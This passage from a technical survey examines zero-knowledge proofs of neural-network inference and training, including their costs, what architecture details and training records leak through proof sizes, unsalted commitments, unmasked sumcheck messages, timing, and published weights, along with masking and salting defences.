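For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's time grows in proportion to M · n², and the proof's length grows in proportion to log(M · n). The code released with *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025) includes a test on a network with 1,024 layers and about 1.07 billion parameters. Proving took 2,091 seconds, about 590 times as long as the 3.5 seconds for the computation itself, and needed 87 gigabytes of memory. Committing to the graph took another 747 seconds, and committing to the weights took 1,277 seconds. The verifier checked the 99-kilobyte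 proof in under 0.2 seconds.

With 16 layers instead of 1,024, the proof is about 87 kilobytes long. It grows by about 2 kilobytes each time the depth doubles, so its length still roughly indicates the depth. A developer could prevent this by padding every proof to the same length. Other programs on the prover's computer are a separate problem. *ZKCache* (2026) notes that zero knowledge covers only the transcript, while the prover's computation still depends on the model's shape.

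The test covers only inference, a single pass of one input through a trained network. The framework could in principle cover training too, because a training step is also a graph of matrix operations. Computing the gradients consists mostly of multiplying by transposed matrices. The main obstacle is proving time. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so at the measured rate, proving one step on a single example would take about 1.7 hours, and 1,000 such steps would take about ten weeks.

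*Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the proof for deep networks. It encodes the architecture in sparse matrices whose dimensions depend on the number of matrices in the network, whereas the dimensions in older encodings depend on the total number of entries. For the 1,024-layer network, this cuts the number of rows from roughly a billion to thousands. Even with a large speed-up, proving a full training run of a big model would still be far from practical, because the prover would have to process every weight at every step.

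### A public checker with a private specification

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang designed their proposal for training from the start. The developer writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step, listing the operations and dimensions of each layer, the optimiser, the batch size, the random seed, the number format and the communication between GPUs. The developer publishes only a hash of the specification, combined with commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. The hash hides the specification only if nobody can guess its contents.

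A public checking program runs inside a zkVM and reads the specification as a secret input. It confirms that the specification matches the hash, then checks the training against each listed operation. The same program works for a small prototype and a trillion-parameter model. An auditor has to inspect the program and the circuits it relies on, but never sees the specification.

The auditor checks a sample of the training computation instead of repeating the training. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device on the network links between servers also hashes the traffic, which makes it hard to fabricate a run afterwards. Later, the auditor picks a step and some random entries from these arrays. The developer reruns the step on its GPUs and proves that the chosen entries follow from the specification and match the earlier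 hashes. If the auditor picks 4,605 random entries from an array, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 percent of the array is about 10⁻²⁰.

Sampling makes the scheme feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking all the matrix arithmetic in one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. At the speed they assume for 1,024 GPUs, the full check would take more than 170 years, compared with about seven hours for the sampled check. But sampling gives the auditor a weaker guarantee. If the auditor samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000, it has a 99 percent chance of missing a single dishonest step.

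### What an auditor could still infer

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that the public record reveals the model's number of layers and approximate scale. Each step records six hashes per layer, so a step with 756 hashes means the model has 126 layers. The scale can be inferred from the storage the run needs or from regulatory filings. They argue that developers already disclose both facts under the rules their system would serve. Their formal definition also makes the number of steps and the training schedule public, so the design protects the architecture much better than the length of the run.

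The positions the auditor samples may reveal more than this, because they are public once the audit begins and have to fall inside the array. If a layer is 16,384 units wide and the auditor samples 4,605 columns at random, the largest column number will probably be within ten of the true width. The checker could prevent this by converting the auditor's random numbers into positions secretly, inside the proof.

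A running counter of operations also discloses information about the architecture. To enforce a limit on total computation, each step's proof carries a public total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(specification, t), where F(t) must not exceed the permitted maximum.

Anyone who sees two consecutive totals can subtract them to get the number of operations in a step. If the difference is 1.76 × 10¹⁷ operations and the batch contains 4.2 million tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives a model of about 7 billion parameters.

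An exact count narrows the possibilities much further. In a model like Llama, with 32 layers of width 4,096 and inner layers of width 11,008, widening the inner layers by 128 units would add about 50 million weights, or less than 1 percent. This would hardly show in a rounded parameter count, but it would change the counter. A competitor could list the plausible combinations of dimensions and discard those that don't match the count. The counter would also show when the developer switched to larger batches or longer text sequences, because the computation per step would jump.

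Enforcing the limit doesn't require publishing these totals. Akgül and colleagues use *homomorphic* commitments, which let a verifier add committed numbers without opening them. Where a regulator needs counters, they disclose only coarse ones. A developer could use the same kind of commitment for the amount of computation in each step and prove only that the sum is below the limit.

The proposal is still a design, and most of its overhead figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from making GPU arithmetic repeatable, but they only estimate the developer's total overhead, at 2 to 10 percent of a $100 million training budget. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They write that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and they call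 this the riskiest part of the plan. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's team put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the computation of training and expected the developer to lose the confidentiality of its architecture. The framework Baker's team proposed relies on secure hardware, such as special features of AI chips or small computing clusters that both sides can inspect. These devices can process confidential weights, data and code, but are limited to outputting little more than a verdict on compliance.

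Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that the criticism applies to existing systems but argue that a different design can avoid it. Architecture-hiding proofs for inference support their position on confidentiality, since they let a verifier check a network's computation without knowing its structure. The disagreement about computational overhead will probably last until someone builds the training system and measures it.

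### Proving that the finished model is close to the best one

A developer can also leave the training run out of the proof. *zkLLMPoT* does this for language models by proving that a committed model predicts a given set of texts as well as claimed. The verifier doesn't learn the number of steps, the batch size or the seed. But it also doesn't learn where the model came from, so a model trained on stolen records would pass if it predicted the texts well enough.

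*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) keeps the link to the training data. It considers models that are trained by minimising a loss L(w) on the committed dataset and have a single best set of weights w*. The prover shows that its weights w lie within a distance ε of w*. Nobody usually knows w* exactly, so the proof must bound the distance indirectly.

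The bound comes from the gradient. Developers often add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to prevent overfitting. If the original loss is *convex*, meaning that it never curves downward, the penalised loss curves upward at a rate of at least λ in every direction. Its gradient is zero at w*, and its length at any other point is at least λ times the distance from w*. Therefore

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

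For example, if λ is 0.1 and the gradient at w has length 0.0005, w is at most 0.005 away from the best model. The circuit computes the gradient in one pass over the records and checks that its length divided by λ is at most ε.

The starting weights, learning rate, number of steps and random seed are not in this statement because none of them affects w*. Removing the seed also prevents the prover from manipulating the model by retraining with many seeds. Tan and colleagues tested this attack by training 1,000 logistic-regression models that differed only in their seeds. On one chess dataset, the choice of seed could flip 13.5 percent of confident predictions, which they define as those with a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55.

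They then drew 1,000 models at random from within a distance ε = 0.01 of the best one. No confident prediction flipped on any of their five datasets, although up to 16 percent of the uncertain ones did. A cheating prover wouldn't choose at random, so they also proved that for a record with features x, the predicted probability from any model within ε can differ from the best model's by at most 0.25 · ‖x‖ · ε. At ε = 0.01, this limit was below 0.05 for most records. Loosening ε to 0.1 gave much less protection, and up to 3.1 percent of confident predictions flipped.

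For a dataset of 30,162 people, the proof took about 13 minutes and 4.3 gigabytes of communication. Its Boolean circuit was about 246 times smaller than one that checked 1,000 passes of training. The proof established an ε of 0.0073, most of which probably comes from rounding. The circuit keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number, so rounding errors can make the model look worse than it is but never better.

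The statement still reveals the loss function, λ and ε, and the circuit's size depends on the number of records and features. The regulator has to know λ or at least limit it. A very large λ pulls the best model towards zero, so a lender that chose λ secretly could pass the check with a model that gives every customer almost the same score. The lender should also agree on a round value of ε in advance, because the smallest ε it can prove depends on the records.

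The method fails when the loss isn't convex. For example, if a model has a single weight w and the loss is (w² − 1)², the best values are w = 1 and w = −1, but the gradient is also zero at w = 0, a local maximum. The check would accept w = 0 as optimal. Adding a penalty with λ above 4 would make the loss convex, but the only minimum would be at w = 0, so the model would learn nothing.

The loss of a deep network generally has many such points. Tan and colleagues cite research on rewriting some networks as convex problems, but their experiments cover only logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple classifiers. They say their techniques cannot be applied to the neural networks that Kaizen targets.

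### When the training algorithm is secret

Hiding the algorithm also reduces what the verifier learns. Suppose the lender proved only that some program, whose hash it had published, turned the committed records into the committed model. The program could ignore the records and output weights the lender had chosen by hand. The proof would be valid, but "trained correctly" would mean only that the lender had run a program it wrote itself.

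The proof therefore has to show that the hidden algorithm satisfies a public rule. The checker that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary, and a developer can also commit to rules such as a maximum amount of computation or the absence of reinforcement learning. The checker would also have to confirm that the operations that compute gradients match those that compute predictions, because the specification lists them separately. Otherwise a developer could use only allowed operations to describe an update that pushed the weights towards values it had picked.

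For the lender, a suitable rule might require it to:

- start from weights that a public generator produced from the regulator's seed;
- draw every batch at random from the committed records, using randomness it cannot choose;
- use every record at least once;
- move the weights against the gradient of the logistic loss at each step, with one constant learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1.

The lender could then keep the exact learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps secret. The learning rate has to be constant because a lender that could change it for each batch could steer the model by giving more weight to the batches it preferred.

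A regulator concerned only with the data could use a narrower rule. The proofs of Akgül and colleagues, for example, show that every training example came from an approved set and that the trainer respected its quotas. But if the algorithm were secret, even this rule would have to limit what the program could contain, because a lender could otherwise write weights trained on forbidden records into the program as constants. The checker could prevent this by accepting only short specifications made of standard operations, with no room for millions of stored numbers.

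## Leaks from commitments, proof messages and implementations

A system can satisfy a correct zero-knowledge theorem and still leak information if one of its parts, such as a commitment, does not hide its contents. The simulator of Garg and colleagues must generate the commitments itself, but the simulator in Sharma's theorem receives the published commitments as input, so that theorem does not limit what someone could learn from the commitments alone.

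### Commitments that anyone can recompute

Sharma's protocol, zkMLProv, lets an auditor check whether a company trained on a bank's customer records. The bank computes a short string from each record and stores the strings in a *zero-knowledge set*, a tree of hiding commitments that Micali, Rabin and Kilian devised. The bank publishes only the root of the tree and can later prove that a given string is or isn't in the set without revealing any other entry.

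Before training starts, the company publishes the same kind of string for each of its own records. The bank later sends the auditor a proof of membership or absence for each of these strings. In tests with honest parties and 4,096 training records, of which 5 to 100 percent came from the bank, the auditor identified all of the bank's records and made no false matches. A dishonest company could probably escape detection by slightly changing one amount in each stolen record, because the strings match only if the records are identical. It could also train on one dataset and publish strings for another, which Sharma names as the main open problem.

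The matching requires the bank and the company to get the same string from the same record without sharing a secret, so the string is a commitment with no randomness. For a record with 23 features and a label, the values v₀ to v₂₃ give

C = v₀·L₀ + v₁·L₁ + … + v₂₃·L₂₃,

where L₀ to L₂₃ are points on an elliptic curve that anyone can calculate from the public setup parameters. Working backwards from C is hard, but anyone can guess a record, compute its string and compare. The bank finds its own records in exactly this way, except that it doesn't have to guess.

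Sharma acknowledges that outsiders can test guesses too. He considers this infeasible for continuous features with many possible values, but a real concern for binary features and others with few values. The number format makes the problem somewhat worse. The prototype scales each feature to between −1 and 1 and keeps 16 binary places, so even a bill amount has only about 131,000 possible values. At one guess per millisecond, someone who knew the rest of a customer's record could find a missing bill amount in about two minutes.

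Suppose instead that the missing values are six monthly repayment codes, with 11 possibilities each, and whether the customer defaulted. Trying all 11⁶ × 2, or about 3.5 million, combinations would take an hour. Because C is a plain sum, the attacker can instead subtract the known part from C, list the 1,331 possible contributions of the first three codes, and look for one that adds up to the remainder when combined with one of the 2,662 possible contributions of the other three codes and the default status. This takes about four seconds. An attacker who knew none of the twelve bill and payment amounts still could not guess them, since they have about 2²⁰⁴ combinations.

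A successful guess confirms that the person's record was in the training data. If the auditor's findings are public, it also shows whether the person was a customer of the bank.

Publishing commitments repeatedly can also expose a deleted record. The company also commits to each feature as a whole column, again without randomness. Suppose it honours a deletion request by replacing one customer's record with zeros, then publishes new commitments under the same setup. The changed string shows which position is affected. If an observer subtracts the new column commitment from the old one, the other customers' values cancel out, leaving the deleted value multiplied by a known point. The observer can then recover the whole record in under an hour by trying 131,000 values for each of 23 features, without knowing anything about the customer beforehand.

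Sharma suggests adding randomness to the commitments as a next step. This would stop guessing, but Sharma also explains that the strings are deterministic because randomness would break the matching. If the bank and the company used different random values, the same record would produce different strings. They could share a key kept secret from outsiders, but each could still test guesses about the other's records. A safer design would have the company prove in zero knowledge how its randomised commitments correspond to the strings in the bank's set, though this would make the proof more complicated.

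### Guessing a hashed specification

A hash has the same weakness if someone can guess its input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design keeps the training specification private, have the developer publish

h = H(H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀)),

where ‖ joins strings together and the two roots are commitments to the dataset and the starting weights. If h were the only public value, an outsider would have to guess all three inputs at once. But the protocol also makes the two roots public, so a competitor can try one specification after another until h matches.

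The formula contains no *salt*, a random string hashed together with a value to prevent guessing. But the specification includes the seeds for shuffling the data and for other random choices in training, and a secret seed can serve the same purpose. Suppose a competitor has narrowed the dimensions, batch size and software settings down to 8 million plausible combinations. If the developer used 42 as its only seed, the competitor could test them all in seconds. A random 32-bit seed would raise the number of candidates to about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Testing them would take 13 months on a machine that makes a billion guesses per second, or a few days on a hundred of these machines. A random 128-bit seed would make the search infeasible.

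However, the training seed is not always secret. A regulator may choose it to stop the developer from trying many seeds, and can then test guesses about everything else in the specification. The developer can prevent this by adding a separate secret salt of 256 random bits, which the checking program reads as another private input.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take a similar precaution with the device that records network traffic between servers. In their security analysis, the device computes its hashes with a secret key, because otherwise a verifier who knew what the traffic probably looked like could test guesses against the hashes.

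### What an unmasked sumcheck message reveals

Proof messages can leak information even if every commitment hides its contents. Many proofs of training use the sumcheck protocol, which shows that the numbers in a long table add up to a claimed total. In each round, the prover splits the table in half and sends the sum of each half. The verifier checks that the two sums add up to the expected total, then sends a random number r. Both sides use r to merge the halves, replacing each pair of entries a and b with (1 − r)·a + r·b. After a few rounds only one number remains, and the verifier checks it against a commitment to the original table.

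Sharma uses this protocol to prove the sum of the model's predictions over a batch. For each record in the dataset, the table contains the model's prediction if the record is in the batch and zero otherwise. If there are four records and their entries are 3, 0, 5 and 0, the prover's first message contains the half-sums 3 and 5, which add up to 8.

Suppose the verifier sends r = 4. (In practice it picks r from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers.) Merging the first record with the third gives (1 − 4)·3 + 4·5 = 11, and merging the second with the fourth gives 0. The prover sends 11 and 0, and the verifier checks that they add up to the merged half-sums, (1 − 4)·3 + 4·5 = 11.

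The verifier now knows three facts about the entries a, b, c and d:

- a + b = 3
- c + d = 5
- −3a + 4c = 11

If the verifier also knows that the predictions are non-negative whole numbers, the only solution is 3, 0, 5, 0. The verifier therefore learns both predictions and that the batch consists of the first and third records.

A single sum leaves more possible contents for a larger table, but the prover has to prove many sums about the same batch. Sharma's protocol needs a separate sumcheck for the gradient of each of the 23 features. Sharma concludes that unmasked messages would let the verifier reconstruct the batch. Reconstruction would be more serious because zkMLProv makes the weights public at every step, so a verifier who knows the batch can trace each change in the weights to a few records.

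### Masking the messages

The prover can prevent this by adding a random *mask* whose entries sum to zero:

| Record | Entry | Mask | Masked entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −9 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The first message now contains 8 and 0 instead of 3 and 5. The total is still 8, but the half-sums now depend on the mask, so the pair reveals only the total. Real protocols draw the mask uniformly from a large finite field, which makes every pair with the right total equally likely.

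The prover must commit to the mask before it sees any of the verifier's random numbers. If the second random number is 2, the original table reduces to (1 − 2)·11 + 2·0 = −11. The verifier then checks that the masked table's final value equals −11 plus the mask's final value.

A cheating prover could claim a false total of 10 by sending half-sums of 6 and 4, which merge to −2, and then −1 and −1, which merge to −1. The check would pass if the mask's final value were 10. The mask −2, 0, 0, 2 sums to zero and has that final value, so a prover who could choose its mask at this point would get the false total accepted. If it had to commit to the mask earlier, it would have to guess the random numbers.

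In a non-interactive proof, the prover obtains the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages. These messages must include the mask commitment, or the prover could change the mask after computing the random numbers.

The verifier also needs to know that the mask sums to zero. If the mask summed to 2, a total of 10 would pass in the same way. Merging the mask with r = ½ in every round gives the average of its entries, so the verifier only needs to ask the prover to show that this average is zero. Sharma's main verification algorithm checks the mask only at the random numbers from the sumcheck and doesn't list this test.

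The prover can use each mask only once. Suppose it reused the mask in the table for the entries 6, 0, 5 and 0. The first message would be 11 and 0. The verifier could subtract the earlier message, 8 and 0, and learn that the first half had grown by 3 and the second half had not changed. Sharma draws a new mask for every feature because reusing one would let the verifier learn about the model's prediction errors.

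### Values that the prover opens

Masking the messages does not protect the values that the prover reveals in the last step. To finish a sumcheck, the prover sends an *evaluation proof*, also called an opening, which shows that a committed table reduces to a certain value for the chosen random numbers. In the example, the mask opens to 101 and the original table to −11. The second value gives the verifier an equation,

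3a − 6b − 4c + 8d = −11.

One such equation reveals little about a large table, but a training proof can contain many. In zkMLProv's version for linear regression, the auditor receives unmasked values of every feature column at three random points per training step. Sharma's proving benchmarks use at most 256 records, so each column has at most 256 unknown entries. After 86 steps the auditor has 258 equations per column, almost certainly enough to solve for every entry. A run of 100 steps, the length Sharma uses to estimate costs, would therefore give the auditor the entire dataset.

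The batch is exposed in a similar way. The company commits to a list of zeros and ones that marks the records in the batch, and with 23 features it opens this list at 25 points per step. For a dataset of 16 records, the auditor can find the batch by solving linear equations from the opened values. The commitment to the list has no randomness either, so an auditor could test guesses about the batch against it.

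The thesis does not draw these conclusions. Its proof of zero knowledge relies on hiding commitments, but its discussion of limitations describes standard commitments of this type as not hiding. Even a hiding commitment would not conceal a value that the prover opens. Sharma notes that each proof for logistic regression reveals one value computed from the model's scores, but regards the information as negligible. That is reasonable for a single value, but not for hundreds of values that depend on the same records.

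The evaluation proof can also leak information. Sharma commits to the columns with the PST commitment scheme. Faonio and Russo point out in *Sumcheck-based zkSNARKs are Non-Malleable* that PST's standard evaluation proofs are not zero-knowledge when the commitments are not hiding, because the proofs contain further information about the committed polynomial.

One remedy is to use hiding commitments and evaluation proofs that are themselves zero-knowledge. The prover can then keep even the opened value secret by committing to it and proving that it satisfies the final check. Faonio and Russo instead randomise the secret data before the prover commits to it, which makes the more efficient standard proofs safe to use. With this approach, their version of HyperPlonk, a general-purpose proof system, needs about half as many group elements as an earlier design that used hiding commitments.

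A column can be represented as a polynomial that equals the records' values when its inputs are zeros and ones. To randomise the data, the prover can add the term ρ·x₁(1 − x₁), where ρ is random. This term is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so the records stay the same. At x₁ = 4, it changes the opened value by −12ρ, so the verifier can't use that value to learn about the records. One random coefficient can protect only one opening, so a column that the prover opens 300 times needs at least 300 random coefficients, or a fresh commitment from time to time.

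Short proofs can leak private data just as long ones can. Without masks, the sumcheck for a batch sum over 256 records takes eight rounds with three numbers each, about 765 bytes in total, while the list of records in the batch fits into 32 bytes. In *zkLLMPoT*, the proof for a model with 1.3 billion parameters is 17 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the model but could hold more than 8 million weights at two bytes each.

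### Masking in prototypes

Zero knowledge is easy to leave out of a prototype, because an unmasked proof still passes every correctness test and usually runs faster. Published descriptions differ in how clearly they show that the tested software includes zero knowledge.

Sun and colleagues commit to the data and weights with Pedersen commitments, which hide the values by multiplying in a fresh random factor. For the sumcheck messages, they cite other researchers' zero-knowledge variants and note that these leak nothing about the data "once employed". Their protocol description gives the sumcheck equations without masks, which leaves unclear whether the measured proving times include masking.

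The description of the *zkLLMPoT* prototype is more explicit and lists zero-knowledge blinding as a feature. The protocol reduces each layer to claims about the values of the weights and activations at random points, so the blinding has to cover those values as well as the sumcheck messages. The team plans to release the code after peer review. Among the earlier systems it compares, it found a public implementation only for the logistic-regression protocol of Garg and colleagues. It found none for Kaizen, ZKAudit or Confidential-DPproof, so outsiders have to rely on the papers for those three.

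If the code is available, an auditor can check for missing masks by running the prover twice on the same data with the verifier's random numbers held fixed. If the sumcheck messages are identical, the prover isn't masking them. Different messages are a good sign but don't prove that the masks are correct, since a prover could mask the messages and still open values in the clear, as zkMLProv does.

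The test would also catch a prover that always starts its random number generator from the same seed, as developers often do to make experiments repeatable. Anyone who knew the seed could recreate the masks and subtract them. Sharma's prototype generates its public setup parameters from fixed seeds, and Sharma notes that a real deployment would use a joint ceremony instead. The masks need their own secret source of randomness, which cannot be the training seed if the auditor knows it.

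### Proving time and memory

Zero knowledge covers only the transcript, so the prover's running time and memory use can still depend on the secret data. In many proof systems, the prover spends much of its time multiplying each secret value by a curve point and adding the results. Fast software often skips zeros and handles small numbers faster than large ones.

Software that skips zeros when computing a commitment could undo the effect of padding. If a lender pads 30,000 records to 100,000 with zeros, such software takes only about 30 percent as long to commit to the padded dataset as to 100,000 real records. Anyone who can measure the time can estimate the number of customers. Memory use would reveal the same thing if the software stored only the nonzero entries.

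*Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2020) describes a leak of this kind in the deployed software of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. The time the software took to generate a proof depended on the payment amount, so an attacker who could measure that time could learn something about the amount, even though the proof itself revealed nothing.

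Benchmarks of machine-learning proofs usually don't test whether proofs for two models of the same size take different amounts of time because their weights differ. Sharma varies the number of records and features but uses a single dataset, and *zkLLMPoT* fills its test models with synthetic numbers. Their timings show how proof time grows with the size of the problem. To test the effect of the weights, a developer could keep all dimensions fixed and compare, for example, proof times for a model in which half the weights are zero and one that has no zero weights.

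The risk depends on who can observe the prover. An auditor who receives a finished proof weeks after training learns almost nothing about the running time. In an interactive audit, the auditor sees how long each answer takes, but the developer can hide the proving time by always replying after a fixed delay. If proving takes between 41 and 59 seconds, as it does for the smaller models in *zkLLMPoT*, a two-minute delay would be enough.

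A delay doesn't help against a cloud provider or another customer on the same machine, who may be able to observe the computation directly. Other people's jobs can make measurements less precise. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, reports slowdowns of up to 70 times on a shared GPU. But an attacker may be able to average out such noise over many proofs. It is more reliable to use software that performs the same operations and uses the same memory whatever the secret values are, though such software can't take shortcuts such as skipping zeros.

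## What published weights reveal about the training data

A developer can use hiding commitments and mask every proof message, yet still expose its training records by publishing the model. Developers of open-weight language models routinely release their weights, and a regulator might require the weights of a credit-scoring model to test it. The proof can stay zero-knowledge in both cases, but this protects the training records less because the weights themselves can reveal information about them.

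When the weights are published, the simulator receives them as an input, so the definition of zero-knowledge does not limit what they reveal about the training data. An extreme case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new customer by finding the most similar customers in the training set. Training such a model means storing the records, so the published model is a copy of the dataset. A proof that the lender trained it correctly could still be zero-knowledge, because the simulator would receive all the records as part of the model.

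### Weights published after every step

Most models store their training records less directly, but an observer who sees every weight update can sometimes recover records from them. Some protocols, including zkMLProv, publish the weights after each step so that an auditor can check the updates. The list of zkMLProv's limitations in Sharma's thesis does not include this leak.

Suppose a lender trains a linear regression on one record at a time. The first record has features x = (2, −1, 4) and outcome y = 1. The weights and the bias start at zero, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient of the squared error is (prediction − y)·x for the weights and (prediction − y) for the bias. The first prediction is 0, so the error is −1 and the update is

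change in weights = −0.1 · (−1) · (2, −1, 4) = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4),

change in bias = −0.1 · (−1) = 0.1.

Dividing the first line by the second gives (2, −1, 4), which is the customer's record. The step size and the error cancel out, so the observer doesn't need to know either. An observer who knows the step size can also work out the outcome, because a bias change of 0.1 means that the outcome was 1 above the prediction of 0.

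Rounding does little to hide the record, because if the protocol keeps 16 binary places, the recovered features are off by less than 0.001. The division fails only when the model predicts the record almost perfectly. With an error of 0.00005, the bias should change by 0.000005, which rounds to zero, so there is nothing to divide by. Customers whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately are therefore the most exposed.

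The same division works on a deep network whose first layer is fully connected and has biases. The update changes each first-layer unit's weights by c times x and its bias by c, where c can differ between units, so one unit with a nonzero gradient is enough to recover x.

The optimiser affects how much the weights reveal. On its first step, AdamW divides each gradient by its own size, so every weight moves up or down by about the full learning rate. In the example, the observer would learn only that the features are positive, negative and positive. Later updates mix gradients of different sizes and reveal more.

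### Larger batches and gradient inversion

When a batch contains several records, the observer sees a mixture of them. If the first batch also contains a customer with features (0, 3, 2) and outcome 3, the errors are −1 and −3. After averaging over the two records, the weights move by (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) and the bias by 0.2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change now gives (0.5, 2, 2.5), an average in which the second customer counts three times as much as the first.

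More training steps don't always let an observer separate the individual records. If a lender trains a linear regression on all 30,000 customers at every step, each gradient depends on the data only through certain totals, such as the sum of income times age over all customers. With 23 features there are about 320 of these totals, compared with 720,000 values in the dataset. The observer can learn the totals and calculate every average and correlation from them, but can learn nothing more about the data, however long training runs.

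Logistic regression has no such limit, because each customer's error is a nonlinear function of the weights. A batch of 256 customers contains 6,144 unknown values, and each step on it gives the observer 24 equations. After 256 steps on the same batch, the observer would have as many equations as unknowns, although solving them could still be hard.

Deep networks reveal more per training step because they have more weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) points out that without weight decay, every update to the first layer is a combination of the training inputs. To reconstruct a batch of 16 small colour images with 3,072 values each, an attacker who knew nothing about them would have to find 49,152 values. If the first-layer update reveals the 16-dimensional space that contains the images, each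 image is a combination of 16 known patterns, so the attacker has to find only 16 values per image, or 256 in total.

Attackers can find the remaining values by *gradient inversion*. After a plain gradient step, the change in the weights divided by the step size is the negative of the gradient. The attacker makes up an image and a label, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) and recovered images from batches of up to eight. However, in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2025), Du, Hu and colleagues studied systems in which many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates, and found the attacks limited and fragile under practical conditions.

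A developer can make inversion harder by publishing the weights every hundred steps instead of every step. The attacker then sees the sum of a hundred updates, each computed at weights it doesn't know. Simple division no longer works, but the records aren't guaranteed to stay hidden.

### An attacker who knows every record but one

If the lender publishes only the final weights of a logistic regression with 23 features, the attacker has 24 numbers from the whole training run, far too few to determine the records of 30,000 customers. But an attacker who already knows 29,999 of those records has only one left to find.

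Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study this attacker. For convex models such as logistic regression, they recover the missing record with a formula, which works because the gradients of all the records and any penalty term sum to zero at the best model.

A regression line through three points shows how. The attacker knows the points (0, 0) and (1, 3), and the published model predicts 1 for every input. On the known points its errors, prediction minus outcome, are 1 and −2. At the best fit the errors sum to zero, so the error on the missing point must be 1. The errors multiplied by the inputs must also sum to zero:

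1 · 0 + (−2) · 1 + 1 · x = 0.

This gives x = 2. The model predicts 1 with an error of 1, so the outcome is 0 and the missing record is (2, 0).

Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train a second network to reconstruct the missing record. The attacker adds a stand-in for that record to the known ones, trains a copy of the model, and repeats this with many different stand-ins. The attacker then uses the copies and their stand-ins to train the second network to turn a model's weights into a picture of the missing record. The attack worked on classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), but it failed when the attacker didn't know the initial weights. Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task with their units in a different order, so the copies' weights no longer resemble the target's.

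The assumption that an attacker knows everything in a dataset except one person's data is rarely true. It is most realistic when a developer adds a handful of private records to a public dataset.

### Reconstructing many records from a trained classifier

Attackers can sometimes do without any known records. Haim, Vardi and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an attack that Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) analyse in *No Prior, No Leakage*. It applies to certain networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. After long training, their weights θ approach a solution, up to scaling, that satisfies

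θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of record i, gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that record, and the λᵢ are numbers that are zero or positive. The attacker starts with random candidate records and adjusts them until the equation holds. Only the records closest to the boundary between the classes have a nonzero λ, so the attack can't find the others.

Refael and colleagues prove that the equation generally has many wrong solutions. A linear model, where gᵢ is the record itself, illustrates why. If two records with label +1, (2, 1) and (1, 2), each have λ = 1/9, the weights are (1/3, 1/3). A single record (1.5, 1.5) with λ = 2/9 gives the same weights, and so does the pair (101.5, −98.5) and (−98.5, 101.5) with λ = 1/9 each. For two-layer networks whose training records don't span the whole input space, Refael and colleagues show that false solutions can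 lie arbitrarily far from the real data.

An attacker therefore needs outside knowledge, such as the range of valid pixel values. In experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR images, reconstructions moved further from the real records as this knowledge got weaker. Longer training also made the attack harder, although it brings the weights closer to satisfying the equation.

Attackers do better when they also have the initial weights. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, trained a two-layer network on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class. Given the trained weights and the last layer's initial weights, they recovered images that looked the same as the originals. The last layer had four weights for every pixel value in the training set, or about 1.2 million in total. Reconstruction also worked after they deleted part of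 the network, provided the network was larger to begin with.

Tansley and colleagues extend this approach to networks with up to five layers, again on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images. They use the first layer to find the space that contains the images and the last layer to locate them within it. On synthetic data, this required networks about half as wide as searching the full space did. They also prove that a sufficiently wide two-layer network reveals an approximation of every training record with high probability, if its first layer is random and only the second is trained.

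These results don't contradict those of Refael and colleagues, whose attacker sees only the final weights. The change in the first layer's weights rules out any false solution outside the span of the real images. It would rule out fewer with a larger dataset, and none if the dataset had 3,072 or more sufficiently varied images, because those span the entire space of possible images.

The successful experiments also used very wide networks trained until they fitted the data almost perfectly. Ordinary image classifiers learn from far more than 100 images, so the results show only that weights can contain a small dataset. Fine-tuning an open model on a small private dataset is more worrying, because anyone can download the starting weights.

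### Text memorised by language models

A large language model cannot contain its whole dataset. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, while 2 trillion training tokens at two bytes each take up 4 terabytes. But the model can memorise parts of the data word for word.

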